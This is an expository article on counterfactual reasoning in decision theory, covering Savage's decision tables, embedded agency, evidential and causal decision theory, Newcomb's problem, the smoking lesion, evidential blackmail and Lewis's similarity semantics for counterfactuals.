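# Counterfactual reasoning about the consequences of actions

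## What a decision needs from "if I took this action"

Decision theory is the study of how an agent (a person, an organisation or a machine) should choose between actions when it is unsure what they will lead to. In most versions of the theory, roughly, the agent should work out what would happen if it took each action, then take the one with the best result. Counterfactual reasoning about the consequences of actions is the first step. It is hard to define because the agent will take only one of the actions it compares. Philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists have given the "if" several different meanings, and in some cases these lead to different choices.

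Suppose someone can take one of two bills on a table, a $5 or a $10, and cares only about the money. They should take the $10 because of how two statements compare: "if I took the $10, I would have $10" and "if I took the $5, I would have $5". Call any statement of this form a hypothetical, whatever the "if" turns out to mean. After taking the $10, they can check the first hypothetical by looking in their hand, but no observation will let them check the second. The choice depends equally on both, because if taking the $5 would have brought them $50, taking the $10 was a mistake.

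The puzzle is easiest to see in a deterministic setting, which is where Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, place it. A deterministic program sits in a deterministic environment, so there is exactly one action that it is going to select. To evaluate any other action, one has to describe a world in which a deterministic part of the environment does something that it does not do. (There is also a question about which actions such a program "could" take at all. Soares and Fallenstein set it aside and assume that the list of actions is given.)

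### Savage's table

The usual way to write down a decision comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) defines the world as whatever the person deciding is concerned about. A state is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant. A consequence, or outcome, is anything that may happen to the person. An act is a function that assigns one outcome to each state.

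In Savage's example, a cook making an omelet has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth egg that may be rotten. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. Shaffer (2008), in *Decision Theory, Intelligent Planning and Counterfactuals*, adds a utility to each outcome, a number for how much the cook values it, shown here in brackets.

| Action | Egg is good | Egg is rotten |
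|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | six-egg omelet (6) | no omelet, five good eggs destroyed (1) |
| Break into saucer | six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash (4) | five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash (3) |
| Throw away | five-egg omelet, one good egg destroyed (2) | five-egg omelet (5) |

Such numbers need not be arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains how to get them from choices between lotteries. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam. If they find Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then on a scale that puts Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 3/4. The zero point and the unit can be chosen freely, as on a temperature scale.

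The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities in its row, with each state weighted by its probability. Writing f for the action, f(s) for its outcome in state s, u for utility and P for probability:

U(f) = Σ u(f(s)) · P(s), summed over all states s.

If the egg is equally likely to be good or rotten, breaking it into the bowl scores 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.5. The other two actions also score 3.5, so in Shaffer's example the cook may do any of them. If the chance of a good egg rises to 90%, the bowl scores 5.5, the saucer 3.9 and the bin 2.3, so under the rule the cook should break the egg into the bowl.

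An act in this scheme can also be a plan. Savage replaces "break into bowl" with several acts, one of which is to break the egg into the bowl and, if that ends badly, have toast. Later writers call this kind of plan a policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to each thing the agent might observe. Savage thought it ridiculous to expect anyone to choose a single policy for the rest of their life, but he could not give a general rule for how small a part of the world to consider instead.

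### Where the function comes from

Savage's formula for expected utility takes as inputs claims about what would happen if someone took each action. These claims are already in the decision table before the calculation begins. For example, the cell for "break into bowl" and "rotten" holds the claim that if the cook broke a rotten egg into the bowl, there would be no omelet.

Savage saw that a person might not know which outcome to write in a cell of the table. A cook, for example, might be unsure whether one rotten egg would spoil a six-egg omelet. Savage's remedy is to add states. The egg is either good or rotten, and a rotten egg either would or would not spoil the omelet, so there are four states, and within each the outcome is certain again. Savage thought it obvious that this works in full generality, and it does work as a way to fill in the table. But a state can now include the fact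 that a rotten egg would spoil the omelet if it went in, which is another hypothetical. The remedy lets the cook be uncertain about hypotheticals without explaining what makes one true.

Shaffer argues that a complete description of a decision needs statements of the form "if the agent did this and the world were in that state, this outcome would result", together with their probabilities. The definitions alone don't rule out that cracking the egg would turn the eggs to gold. Shaffer concludes that if acts are just functions, and the agent knows no causal laws, all acts become identical. That seems too strong, since two different functions are still different, but the definitions don't specify which function belongs to which piece of behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example with an umbrella. Savage's theory covers every possible function from states to outcomes, including one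 that assigns "miserable wet stroll" both to rain and to no rain, and nobody can perform that act. So something beyond the definition has to connect what a person does to a row of the table.

### Outside the game and inside the world

For some agents, the connection between action and outcome is already well defined. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a player called Alexei, who sees a video game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. The game is a function from button presses to pixels. The answer to "What would happen if I pressed jump?" is the function's value for that input, which is defined even for buttons Alexei never presses. Alexei may not know which game this is, but can consider each possible game and work out its response. Nothing in the game depends on how Alexei thinks, because Alexei is not in it.

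The best-known formal model of such an agent is AIXI, proposed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI assigns some probability to every environment that a computer program could generate, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. The environments are programs that take actions as input, so AIXI's definition already includes the function Savage needs. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls AIXI a Cartesian dualist because its model assumes that it interacts with the environment from the outside and that nothing there can overwrite its policy.

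Demski and Garrabrant's other character, Emmy, lives in the world she is trying to improve. She has no function to feed actions into, only an environment that contains her, and the action she takes is one more fact about that environment. A complete description of the environment would include her taking the ten, but not what would happen if she took the five.

This problem is worse for an agent that is a computer program. Savage says in a footnote that his ideal person "cannot be uncertain about decidable mathematical propositions". A statement of what a given program outputs on a given input is such a proposition, provided that the program halts. A program that knew its own code and met Savage's standard would therefore know which action it was going to take before comparing its options.

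The right function for the bills, that you get what you take, is easy to write down from Alexei's position. Anyone who writes it down has already divided the world into an agent and "the rest of the universe with a hole for the agent", and can try different agents in the hole. Demski and Garrabrant think that most of the difficulty is in making this division. Emmy has to make it from inside the world, and she can't observe her functional relationship to her surroundings.

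### Which "if"?

Emmy might try to use only plain facts instead of a function. The material conditional of elementary logic, "if A then B", depends only on whether A and B are true. It is false when A is true and B is false, and true in every other case. In particular, it is true whenever A is false.

Suppose that Emmy will in fact take the ten. Then "I take the $5" is false, and each of these material conditionals is true:

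- If I take the $5, I get $5.
- If I take the $5, I get nothing.
- If I take the $5, I get a million dollars.

Logicians have known this oddity for more than a century as one of the paradoxes of material implication, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals* recounts. The material conditional can't fill in Savage's table, which needs one outcome per cell, because it attaches every outcome to every action the agent does not take and singles out an outcome only for the action the agent does take. These extra conditionals can also make the worse bill look better. If Emmy takes the $5, it is true, in this sense, that if she takes the $10 she gets nothing. An agent that searches for proofs of such conditionals can end up taking the $5 because it has found one.

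Everyday language has other uses of "if", and grammar marks a difference between two of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* gives a pair of sentences that goes back to the philosopher Ernest Adams:

- If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did.
- If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have.

Almost anyone accepts the indicative conditional "If Oswald did not shoot Kennedy, someone else did," because Kennedy was shot. To accept the counterfactual "If Oswald had not shot Kennedy, someone else would have," we have to believe something more, perhaps that a second gunman was waiting. We judge the indicative by keeping the evidence that Kennedy is dead and asking who else could have shot him. For the counterfactual, we suppose that Oswald did not shoot him and ask how that day would have gone, including whether Kennedy would have died.

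The same distinction applies to the choice between the bills. Emmy, who is sure that she will take the ten, may accept "if I end up with the $5, I misread the numbers", because a misreading is the most likely explanation of that outcome. She would not infer that reaching for the five would make her misread anything. In English, "if I took the $5" can introduce either thought. The name "counterfactual" is also slightly misleading, because it suggests that the "if" part is false. Decision theorists use it for claims about what would happen if something were so, whether or not it is so. An agent who is still deliberating does not know which of its counterfactuals have a false "if" part.

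### Two cases where the readings come apart

In the problem with the bills, it is hard to get any sensible hypothetical at all. Two other problems have many sensible hypotheticals that disagree with each other.

In Newcomb's problem, as *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) presents it, an agent stands before two boxes. The clear box holds $1,000, and the opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already made her prediction and left. She put the million in the opaque box if and only if she foresaw that the agent would take only that box.

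| Action | Opaque box is full | Opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The dispute about this table is over its columns, not its payoffs. Savage's formula uses a single probability P(s) for each state, the same for every row. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes states as features of the world that the agent has no control over, and the contents of a box that someone filled earlier seem to fit that description. But the box is usually full for people who leave the $1,000 behind and usually empty for people who take it, which raises the question of whether the probability of "full" should differ between the rows. One can also draw a table for the same problem with "the predictor was right" and "the predictor was wrong" as the columns. In the table above, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in each column. In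 the redrawn one, it pays $999,000 less if the predictor was right and $1,001,000 more if she was wrong. Choosing between the tables requires a view about what depends on the agent's action, which Savage's definitions do not provide.

The twin Prisoner's Dilemma replaces the predictor with a copy. Two identical deterministic agents, each of whom knows that the other is identical, must separately choose to cooperate or defect, without communicating. Soares and Fallenstein use these payoffs for the agent whose choice is in the row:

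| Agent's choice | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

Since the twins are identical, the cells with 3 and 0 will never occur. But neither twin's action causes the other's, so it is unclear whether an agent may ignore those cells when it asks what would happen if it defected. It could suppose that its twin would defect too, or that its twin would still do whatever it was going to do. Demski and Garrabrant raise this question with two robots that run the same source code and have had the same experiences. They ask whether one robot should act as if it controlled both.

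The two problems are closely related. *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis, 1979) describes two prisoners who can each take or leave $1,000, and who each receive $1,000,000 if and only if the other leaves the thousand. One way to predict what someone will do is to watch a replica of them, and a fellow prisoner who thinks alike can serve as that replica. The replica can be far less than 99% accurate. Lewis calculated that, with these payoffs, the two main conceptions of rational choice conflict once the agent's average estimate of the replica's reliability exceeds 0.5005, which is barely better than chance.

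Much of the debate about these cases is between three decision theories, which differ in what they assume would be true if the agent took a given action. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the action with the best expected outcome, treating the fact that it takes that action as evidence. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) builds on a version of EDT in its formal model of agents that are part of the universe they predict. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the action with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the action does not cause. Under functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision algorithm wherever that algorithm runs, including inside a twin or a predictor.

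## Treating the action as evidence

Under evidential decision theory, "if I took this action" means "if I learned that I take this action". The agent adds that piece of news to its beliefs and works out what else it should then expect. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed the theory in *The Logic of Decision*, first published in 1965. Writing a for an action, o for an outcome and u for utility, Jeffrey's rule is to choose the action with the highest value of

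V(a) = Σ P(o | a) · u(o), summed over all outcomes o.

P(o | a) is the probability of the outcome given the action, which equals P(o and a) / P(a). So the only probabilities the rule needs come from a single joint distribution, a list of how probable each combination of action and outcome is. The list contains no information about what causes what. Jeffrey wanted it that way, according to Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*: the aim was to handle decisions in which the state of the world depends on the act, without using causal concepts. One novelty is that the agent's own actions get probabilities, which they do not have in Savage's theory. (If an action has probability zero, the formula divides by zero, which causes trouble for agents that can predict their own choice.)

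The lecture notes *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* apply Jeffrey's rule to a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Passing is worth 1 to the student after studying and 5 without studying, while failing is worth −8 after studying and −2 without. Not studying is therefore better whether the student passes or fails. But the student expects to pass with probability 0.9 after studying and 0.2 otherwise. Jeffrey's rule gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1 for studying and 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6 for not studying, so the student should study. Getting this answer from Savage's formula would require replacing "pass" and "fail" with states that do not depend on the choice.

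### Good news in Newcomb's problem

An agent who learns that she takes only the opaque box should be 99% sure that it is full, because the predictor is right 99% of the time. If she learns that she takes both boxes, she should be 99% sure that the opaque one is empty. So

V(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

V(both boxes) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

and an EDT agent takes one box. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a competent predictor can follow this reasoning too, so she fills the box and the agent leaves rich.

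The agent does not have to believe that her choice puts money in the box. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* compares this kind of link to tossing a coin of unknown bias. Heads on the first toss is evidence of heads on the second, although the first toss has no influence on the second. Jeffrey's rule treats such a link the same way as the link between studying and passing.

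An agent who treats her action as evidence may, oddly, pay to avoid information. Suppose she could look inside the opaque box before choosing. Whatever she saw, she would take both boxes, because her choice would no longer be evidence about what the opaque box contained. The predictor would foresee this and probably leave that box empty. She therefore expects about $990,000 if she doesn't look and about $11,000 if she does, so she would pay a large sum not to look.

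### The smoking lesion

According to the lecture notes, tobacco companies in the 1950s suggested that smoking does not cause cancer and that a genetic disposition causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. The suggestion was false, but philosophers adopted it as a standard test for EDT, usually with a lesion in place of the gene.

Suppose that 20% of people have the lesion. Of these, 80% smoke, against 20% of everyone else. Cancer strikes 50% of people with the lesion and 5% of people without it, whether or not they smoke. Out of 1,000 people:

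| | Smokers | Cancers among smokers | Non-smokers | Cancers among non-smokers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion | 160 | 80 | 40 | 20 |
| No lesion | 160 | 8 | 640 | 32 |
| Everyone | 320 | 88 | 680 | 52 |

Among smokers, 88 out of 320 (27.5%) get cancer, compared with 52 out of 680 non-smokers (7.6%). If smoking is worth +1 to the agent and cancer −100, then V(smoke) = 1 − 27.5 = −26.5 and V(abstain) = −7.6, so an EDT agent who knows only these figures abstains.

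Within each of the first two rows, though, smokers and non-smokers get cancer at the same rate, and abstaining can't move the agent from one row to the other. An agent who abstains gives up a small pleasure without changing the risk of cancer, so an agent who calculates with an intervention on smoking would smoke. David Lewis described EDT as "an irrational policy of managing the news", a phrase that Soares and Fallenstein repeat. The smoking lesion is the usual illustration.

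The smoking lesion problem is not a very good test of EDT. If everyone in the population followed EDT and believed the problem's figures, nobody would smoke, and the figures could not have come from that population. *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, a LessWrong forum post, calls the problem ill-posed for this reason. Yudkowsky and Soares, who reject EDT, also think the problem is unfair to it and recommend that philosophers drop it. For the problem to work, the agent would have to belong to a population that decides in some other way, not know this, and also not know its own desires.

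### The tickle defence

Defenders of EDT have objected most strongly to the assumption that the agent doesn't know its own desires. A lesion presumably makes people smoke by making them want to, and people can usually tell what they want. Suppose that everyone with the lesion feels an urge to smoke, and so do 20% of the others. Of the people who feel the urge, 80% smoke, against 5% of those who don't. These assumptions reproduce every number in the table. But within each group, smokers and nonsmokers get cancer at the same rate, which is 30% for people with the urge and 5% for people without it.

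An agent who notices the urge gets V(smoke) = 1 − 30 = −29 and V(abstain) = −30. One who notices no urge, but would still get +1 from smoking, gets −4 and −5. The EDT agent smokes in both cases, because once the agent knows whether the urge is present, smoking gives no further evidence about the hidden cause. Philosophers call this reply the tickle defence, after the idea that the hidden cause produces a noticeable tickle.

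The philosopher Ellery Eells generalized the argument in the early 1980s, and Huttegger (2023) sets out the reasoning in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*. A hidden cause can influence a rational person's choice only through that person's beliefs and desires. If they already know their own beliefs and desires, the choice gives them no further evidence about the hidden cause. If t stands for this self-knowledge, then P(s | a and t) = P(s | t) for every state s and action a. Each state then has the same probability in every row of the table, so the evidential and causal calculations agree.

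Both steps of the argument are open to question. Bas van Fraassen imagined a gene that affects whether an intention to smoke leads to smoking, so the act gives evidence of the gene that the desire does not. Arif Ahmed replied that the agent is really choosing whether to try to smoke, and trying is no evidence of the gene. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a commentary on Ahmed's work, finds this reply plausible but raises a greater worry about self-knowledge. An agent can maximise expected utility relative to its actual desires without knowing what they are, so nothing in EDT guarantees that it will notice a tickle. Lewis similarly complained that a theory of rational choice should also advise people who know themselves imperfectly. Huttegger answers that a comparison of two theories should use the best version of each, and that an agent needs access to its beliefs and desires before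 any theory can guide it.

If the defence succeeds, it also applies to Newcomb's problem, where it leads the EDT agent to take both boxes and give up the $990,000. Whether it succeeds there depends on how the agent deliberates. Skyrms modelled an agent who leans further towards whichever option currently has the higher value. As she becomes surer of what she will do, her choice carries less evidence about the box. She starts undecided and leans towards taking one box, which brings the probabilities of a full box given one-boxing and given two-boxing closer together. When they differ by 0.001, the extra $1,000 exactly balances the lost chance of the million, and she stops there, almost sure that she will take one box.

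Huttegger thinks the agent has stopped deliberating too soon. Even if the two options are tied for the moment, she has more to learn about herself as long as her choice still carries evidence about what is in the box. In Huttegger's model, she keeps deliberating until her choice no longer carries that evidence, and she takes both boxes. The result covers agents who believe that their choice depends only on their beliefs, utilities and decision rule. If an agent thinks the predictor knows something about her that she can't discover, her choice may continue to carry evidence about the box, and she may take only one.

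Jeffrey tried another way to rule out one-boxing. In the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* he required a choice to be ratifiable, meaning roughly that it still looks best to someone who has decided on it. Skyrms gives a precise definition. Assume that the agent will do a, and update the probabilities of the states on that assumption. Then use these same probabilities to evaluate every action. If none does better than a, then a is ratifiable:

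Σ P(s | a) · u(a, s) ≥ Σ P(s | a) · u(b, s), for every alternative b.

An agent who has decided on one box is 99% sure that the opaque box is full. At those odds one box is worth $990,000 and both are worth $991,000, so one-boxing is not ratifiable. An agent who has decided on both is 99% sure that the opaque box is empty. Both boxes are then worth $11,000 and one is worth $10,000, so two-boxing is ratifiable. By the same test, smoking is ratifiable in the lesion case and abstaining is not. But to apply the test, someone has to pick out states that the agent's act does not influence, and Skyrms says this takes causal judgement, so the joint distribution is no longer enough.

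### Evidential blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein built a case to get around the tickle defence. An artificial agent that trades on the stock market hears a rumour about a company it has invested in. It assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher has also read the agent's source code and can predict perfectly whether it would pay $100 million on receiving a certain message. The researcher sends the message if exactly one of two things is true:

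- there is no scandal, and the agent will pay
- there is a scandal, and the agent will refuse

The message explains all this, without revealing which of the two is true, and asks for $100 million.

Once the message arrives, the agent knows that either it pays and there is no scandal, or it refuses and there is one. Given that it pays, it loses $100 million. Given that it refuses, it loses $150 million. Under EDT it pays, although paying does nothing to prevent a scandal. The full cost appears only when one compares the two kinds of agent before any message has gone out:

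| | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that pays | gets the message, pays $100m | no message, loses $150m | $100.2m |
| Agent that refuses | no message, loses nothing | gets the message, loses $150m | $0.6m |

The paying agent suffers just as many scandals as the refusing one. The $99.6 million difference is the average amount it pays the researcher.

Self-knowledge doesn't help here. A tickle makes the act redundant as evidence, but the message connects the scandal to what the agent actually does, and no fact about the agent's desires removes that connection. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a version with termites instead of the scandal, which they call XOR blackmail ("XOR" means "exactly one of the two"), and point out that an EDT agent pays even if it knows itself perfectly.

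They also say that ratification can't save the agent, since the agent pays even when it knows that it will pay. That holds if ratification only means repeating Jeffrey's calculation with better self-knowledge. On Skyrms's definition, however, paying is not ratifiable, because given that the agent pays, there is no scandal, and refusing in that state would cost nothing. Refusing is ratifiable, because given that the agent refuses, there is a scandal, and paying as well would raise the loss from $150 million to $250 million. But this version of the test works only because it already assumes that the agent's answer can't influence whether there is a scandal.

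Another repair uses no causal information. *Smoking Lesion Steelman* points to "updateless" EDT, in which the agent evaluates policies as if it had not yet received the message. It conditions on "I am an agent that pays when asked" and "I am an agent that refuses", compares $100.2 million with $0.6 million, and refuses. Evidential blackmail is therefore a strong objection to conditioning on the act after the message has arrived, but a much weaker objection to conditioning in general.

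### Ahmed's case for EDT

Ahmed defended EDT in his book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014). According to a review by Weirich (2015), Ahmed argues partly from simplicity, claiming that EDT gives rational decisions without any information about causes. He accepts the tickle defence for the medical examples, so he doesn't see them as a problem for EDT. The only realistic Newcomb problems he admits are versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma between people who think alike, where neither cooperating nor defecting is obviously wrong.

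Ahmed also presses a case called Betting on the Past. Alice thinks that her choice is free but that the past determines it. Let P be the proposition that the past was such as to cause her to take the second of these two bets:

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Second bet | wins $1 | loses $10 |

The first bet is $9 better in both columns, so a CDT agent takes it. But if Alice takes the first bet, P is false and she loses $1, while if she takes the second, P is true and she wins $1. Ahmed thinks the second bet is plainly the sensible one. A causalist can consistently answer that an Alice who takes the first bet would have lost even more on the second, but on this view she should choose a sure loss over a sure gain because of two outcomes she believes can't happen.

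Ahmed also argues against a principle behind two-boxing, that it is irrational to choose something when you know that an alternative would have left you better off. He describes a game in which the transparent box is empty and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor predicted one-boxing. After choosing, but before opening the box, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. A CDT agent may take both boxes and then bet that the prediction was right, since the predictor is reliable. Whatever the prediction was, this yields $25 in total, while taking one box and betting that the prediction was wrong would have yielded $75. An EDT agent who takes one box and bets that the prediction was right is open to the same complaint, since taking both and betting the other way would have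 paid $50 more in either case. But Ahmed does not accept the principle, so the complaint does not count against his own view. Weirich replies that causalists can keep the principle for single choices and reject it for sequences, because an agent directly controls only its current choice.

The best-known argument for one-boxing, which Ahmed endorses, is that one-boxers end up richer. Causalists reply that the two-boxers never had a chance at the million. The lecture notes give an analogy with two buttons marked "dark" and "blonde". Pressing the one that matches your hair pays $1,000 if your hair is dark and $1,000,000 if it is blonde. Almost everyone who presses "blonde" gets rich, but that is no reason for a dark-haired person to press it. The analogy is imperfect, because the predictor responds to what people will choose and hair colour does not. Evidential blackmail raises a different problem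 for the argument. Among agents who have received the message, those who pay lose $50 million less than those who refuse. Among all agents, those who refuse do better by $99.6 million on average. Anyone who argues from who ends up richer therefore needs a reason to count one group and not the other, and the joint distribution does not provide one.

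## Looking to the nearest possible world

Causal decision theorists think an agent should weigh what an action would bring about rather than what it is evidence for. Many of them interpret "if I took this action" using work on ordinary counterfactuals. Robert Stalnaker proposed in 1968 that we judge whether B would be true if A were true by imagining a world where A is true and which is otherwise as much like ours as possible, then checking whether B is true there. David Lewis published a similar account in 1973.

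A possible world, in this usage, is a complete way things could have been, and our own world is one of them. McNamara, in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, states Stalnaker's version with a selection function f. Given a proposition A and a world w, f returns the A-world (a world where A is true) that is most similar to w. Writing A □→ B for "if A were so, B would be",

A □→ B is true at w if and only if B is true at f(A, w).

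Lewis allowed several worlds to tie for most similar. In his version, A □→ B is true if some world where A and B are both true is closer to ours than any world where A is true and B is false. If A is already true, the nearest world where A is true is our own.

This helps with the two bills on the table. Suppose again that Emmy will take the $10. The material conditional "if I take the $5, I get a million dollars" is true because she does not take the $5. Read as a counterfactual, the same sentence is false, because in the nearest world where she takes the $5 bill, it is still a $5 bill. But someone has to supply a ranking of worlds by similarity to evaluate the counterfactual, which the material conditional did not need.

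### From counterfactuals to choices

Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, built a theory of choice on these conditionals. For each action, the agent asks what would happen if she performed it, and weights each outcome by the probability of the matching counterfactual:

U(a) = Σ P(a □→ o) · u(o), summed over all outcomes o.

Jeffrey's rule has P(o | a) in the same place. In Newcomb's problem the two probabilities are very different. Let p be the agent's probability that the opaque box is full. The predictor filled the box or left it empty before the agent arrived, so its contents are the same in the nearest world where she takes one box and in the nearest world where she takes both. Hence

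U(one box) = 1,000,000p

U(both boxes) = 1,001,000p + 1,000(1 − p) = 1,000,000p + 1,000

Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. An agent who expects to take one box will have a high p and one who expects to take both a low p, but each uses the same p for both rows.

The formula works only if there is a fact about which outcome each action would have. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, describes a bet that costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads. There may be no fact about how the coin would have landed if someone had taken the bet. If so, "I would lose $99" and "I would lose $100" are both false. Each gets probability zero, so the formula gives this sure loss a value of 0, the same as refusing the bet.

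Lewis's theory avoids this problem by using dependency hypotheses. A dependency hypothesis, K, is a complete account of what the agent's present choice would and would not affect, among the things that matter to her. She may not know which one is true, so she averages over them:

U(a) = Σ P(K) · V(a and K), summed over all dependency hypotheses K.

V is Jeffrey's expected value, here for doing a when K is true. If an outcome depends on chance, K only has to specify what its chance would be. For a fair coin, K assigns each loss a chance of one half, and the bet has an expected value of −$99.50.

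Newcomb's problem has two dependency hypotheses. Either taking one box would bring nothing and taking both would bring $1,000, or taking one box would bring $1,000,000 and taking both would bring $1,001,000. These match the columns "empty" and "full" in the usual table. "The predictor was right" is not a dependency hypothesis, because whether she was right depends on what the agent now does. Lewis's theory therefore gives a reason to prefer the usual table over one based on whether the predictor was right, which Savage's definitions did not.

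### Imaging

Jordan Howard Sobel and James Joyce stated CDT in terms of imaging, an alternative to conditioning. When an agent conditions on an action, she discards every world where she does something else and scales up the probabilities of the rest in proportion. When she images on it, she moves each world's probability to the nearest world where she performs the action, or divides it among several such worlds if none is uniquely nearest.

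Suppose the agent thinks it 60% likely that she will take one box, and the predictor is right 99% of the time whatever she does. There are four worlds to consider:

| World | Probability now | Conditioned on "one box" | Imaged on "one box" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box, full | 0.594 | 0.99 | 0.598 |
| One box, empty | 0.006 | 0.01 | 0.402 |
| Both boxes, full | 0.004 | 0 | 0 |
| Both boxes, empty | 0.396 | 0 | 0 |

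The largest difference comes from the last row. Imaging moves its probability of 0.396 to the world where she takes one box and finds it empty, since that is the nearest one-box world with the same contents, whereas conditioning discards it. Imaging leaves the probability that the box is full at 0.598, so taking one box is worth $598,000 and taking both is worth $599,000. With conditioning, the corresponding values were $990,000 and $11,000.

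According to Gallow, the main versions of CDT agree, under a few further assumptions, when there is a fact about what each action would lead to. They can disagree in stranger cases. Lewis's formula conditions on the action and the dependency hypothesis together, which is impossible if no world contains both. Daniel Listwa constructs such a case in *The Faulty Signal Problem*, using a remote control that sends signals back in time. Lewis's formula gives no recommendation there, while Sobel's gives one, because it only requires moving each world's probability to worlds where the action is performed. Listwa concludes that a properly causal theory needs imaging.

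### Similar in what respect?

All these calculations start from a ranking of worlds, and people rank worlds differently in different conversations. Frank Jackson gave an example that McNamara retells. Fred stands at the edge of a high roof with no net below, then steps back. One onlooker says that if Fred had jumped, he would have died. Another disagrees, saying that Fred isn't suicidal and would have jumped only if there had been a net, so he would have lived. Neither seems to have said anything false. The first onlooker held the missing net fixed, while the second held fixed Fred's wish to live.

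The onlooker who imagines a net is backtracking, or reasoning from a different act to a different past that would have led to it. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who backtracks can say, "If I took one box, the predictor would have foreseen it, and the box would be full." Gibbard and Harper's formula favours one-boxing if it uses that counterfactual, so their argument for taking both boxes depends on a ban on backtracking. Causal decision theorists defend the ban on the grounds that a backtracking counterfactual does not describe the effects of the act.

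In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979), Lewis looked for the similarity ranking that gives counterfactuals their reading without backtracking. He observed that if he were typing different words today, tomorrow would be different too, but we don't normally say that yesterday would have been different. On his ranking, the nearest world where someone acts differently matches ours exactly until shortly before the act. Then a small violation of our laws of nature brings the act about, and afterwards events follow our laws again. Ahmed's *Causal Decision Theory is false* gives the example of Richard Nixon and the button on a washing machine. In the nearest world where Nixon presses it, perhaps one neuron fires that did not fire in ours. The machine then runs as usual, and his clothes are ready an hour later.

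Philosophers call the violation of the laws of nature a miracle. It has to come a little before the act, as an example from Jonathan Bennett shows. A dam bursts and sweeps away several cars on the road below. If there had been no cars on the road at that moment, nobody would have died, and nobody would have investigated why the cars had suddenly vanished. So the nearest world must depart from ours early enough for the drivers to have gone somewhere else, which means that even Lewis's counterfactuals backtrack a little.

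Matching the past up to the choice is not always enough to pick out the nearest world. In a case credited to Sidney Morgenbesser, someone declines a bet on heads while a truly random coin is in the air, and the coin lands heads. Most people agree that the person would have won by accepting. To get that answer, we have to hold fixed how the coin landed, which happened after the choice. But most people would not say that the bet would have won if the person offering it had flipped a different coin. McNamara's explanation is that the result of the flip causally depends on which coin is flipped, but not on whether the bet is accepted. If that is right, we need to know some causes and effects before we can rank the worlds. Lewis, however, hoped to define causation in terms of counterfactuals.

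### When the past and the laws fix the choice

The laws of nature are deterministic if any two worlds that obey them are either always exactly alike or never exactly alike. If our laws are deterministic, the distant past and the laws together determine what everyone does. So when an agent compares her options, she can't vary her choice while holding both the past and the laws fixed, as Wolfgang Schwarz points out in *Decision-making under determinism*. Yet she controls neither, so it seems that she should hold both fixed.

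Lewis held that if you had done otherwise in a deterministic world, a law of nature would have failed just beforehand. He denied that this gives anyone the power to break laws, since the act would not have caused the violation. McNamara quotes an awkward consequence that Cian Dorr drew from this view. In Dorr's example, Frank has spent his career defending a deterministic law, which is in fact true, and is now debating it in public without a glass of water. On Lewis's ranking of possible worlds, if someone had given Frank a glass of water, the law would have been false and his whole career would have been devoted to a mistake.

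Ahmed's case Betting on the Past turns this kind of oddity into a problem about choice. Alice can raise her hand to take Bet 1, which wins $10 if P is true and loses $1 if P is false, or lower it to take Bet 2, which wins $1 if P is true and loses $10 if P is false. P is roughly the proposition that the past causes her to take Bet 2. In Ahmed's precise version, P is the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, and the laws of the actual world together determine that she lowers her hand.

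On Lewis's ranking, the nearest world where Alice raises her hand and the nearest world where she lowers it both match ours in 10 million BC. P depends only on how things were then, because it specifies which laws to use. So it is true in both worlds or false in both, and Alice should give "if I raised my hand, P would be true" and "if I lowered my hand, P would be true" the same probability, x. Then

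U(Bet 1) = 10x − (1 − x) = 11x − 1

U(Bet 2) = x − 10(1 − x) = 11x − 10

Bet 1 scores $9 more whatever x is, so a CDT agent raises her hand. But Alice knows in advance that she will lose $1 if she raises her hand and win $1 if she lowers it. A bookmaker could keep taking a dollar from her by repeating the offer.

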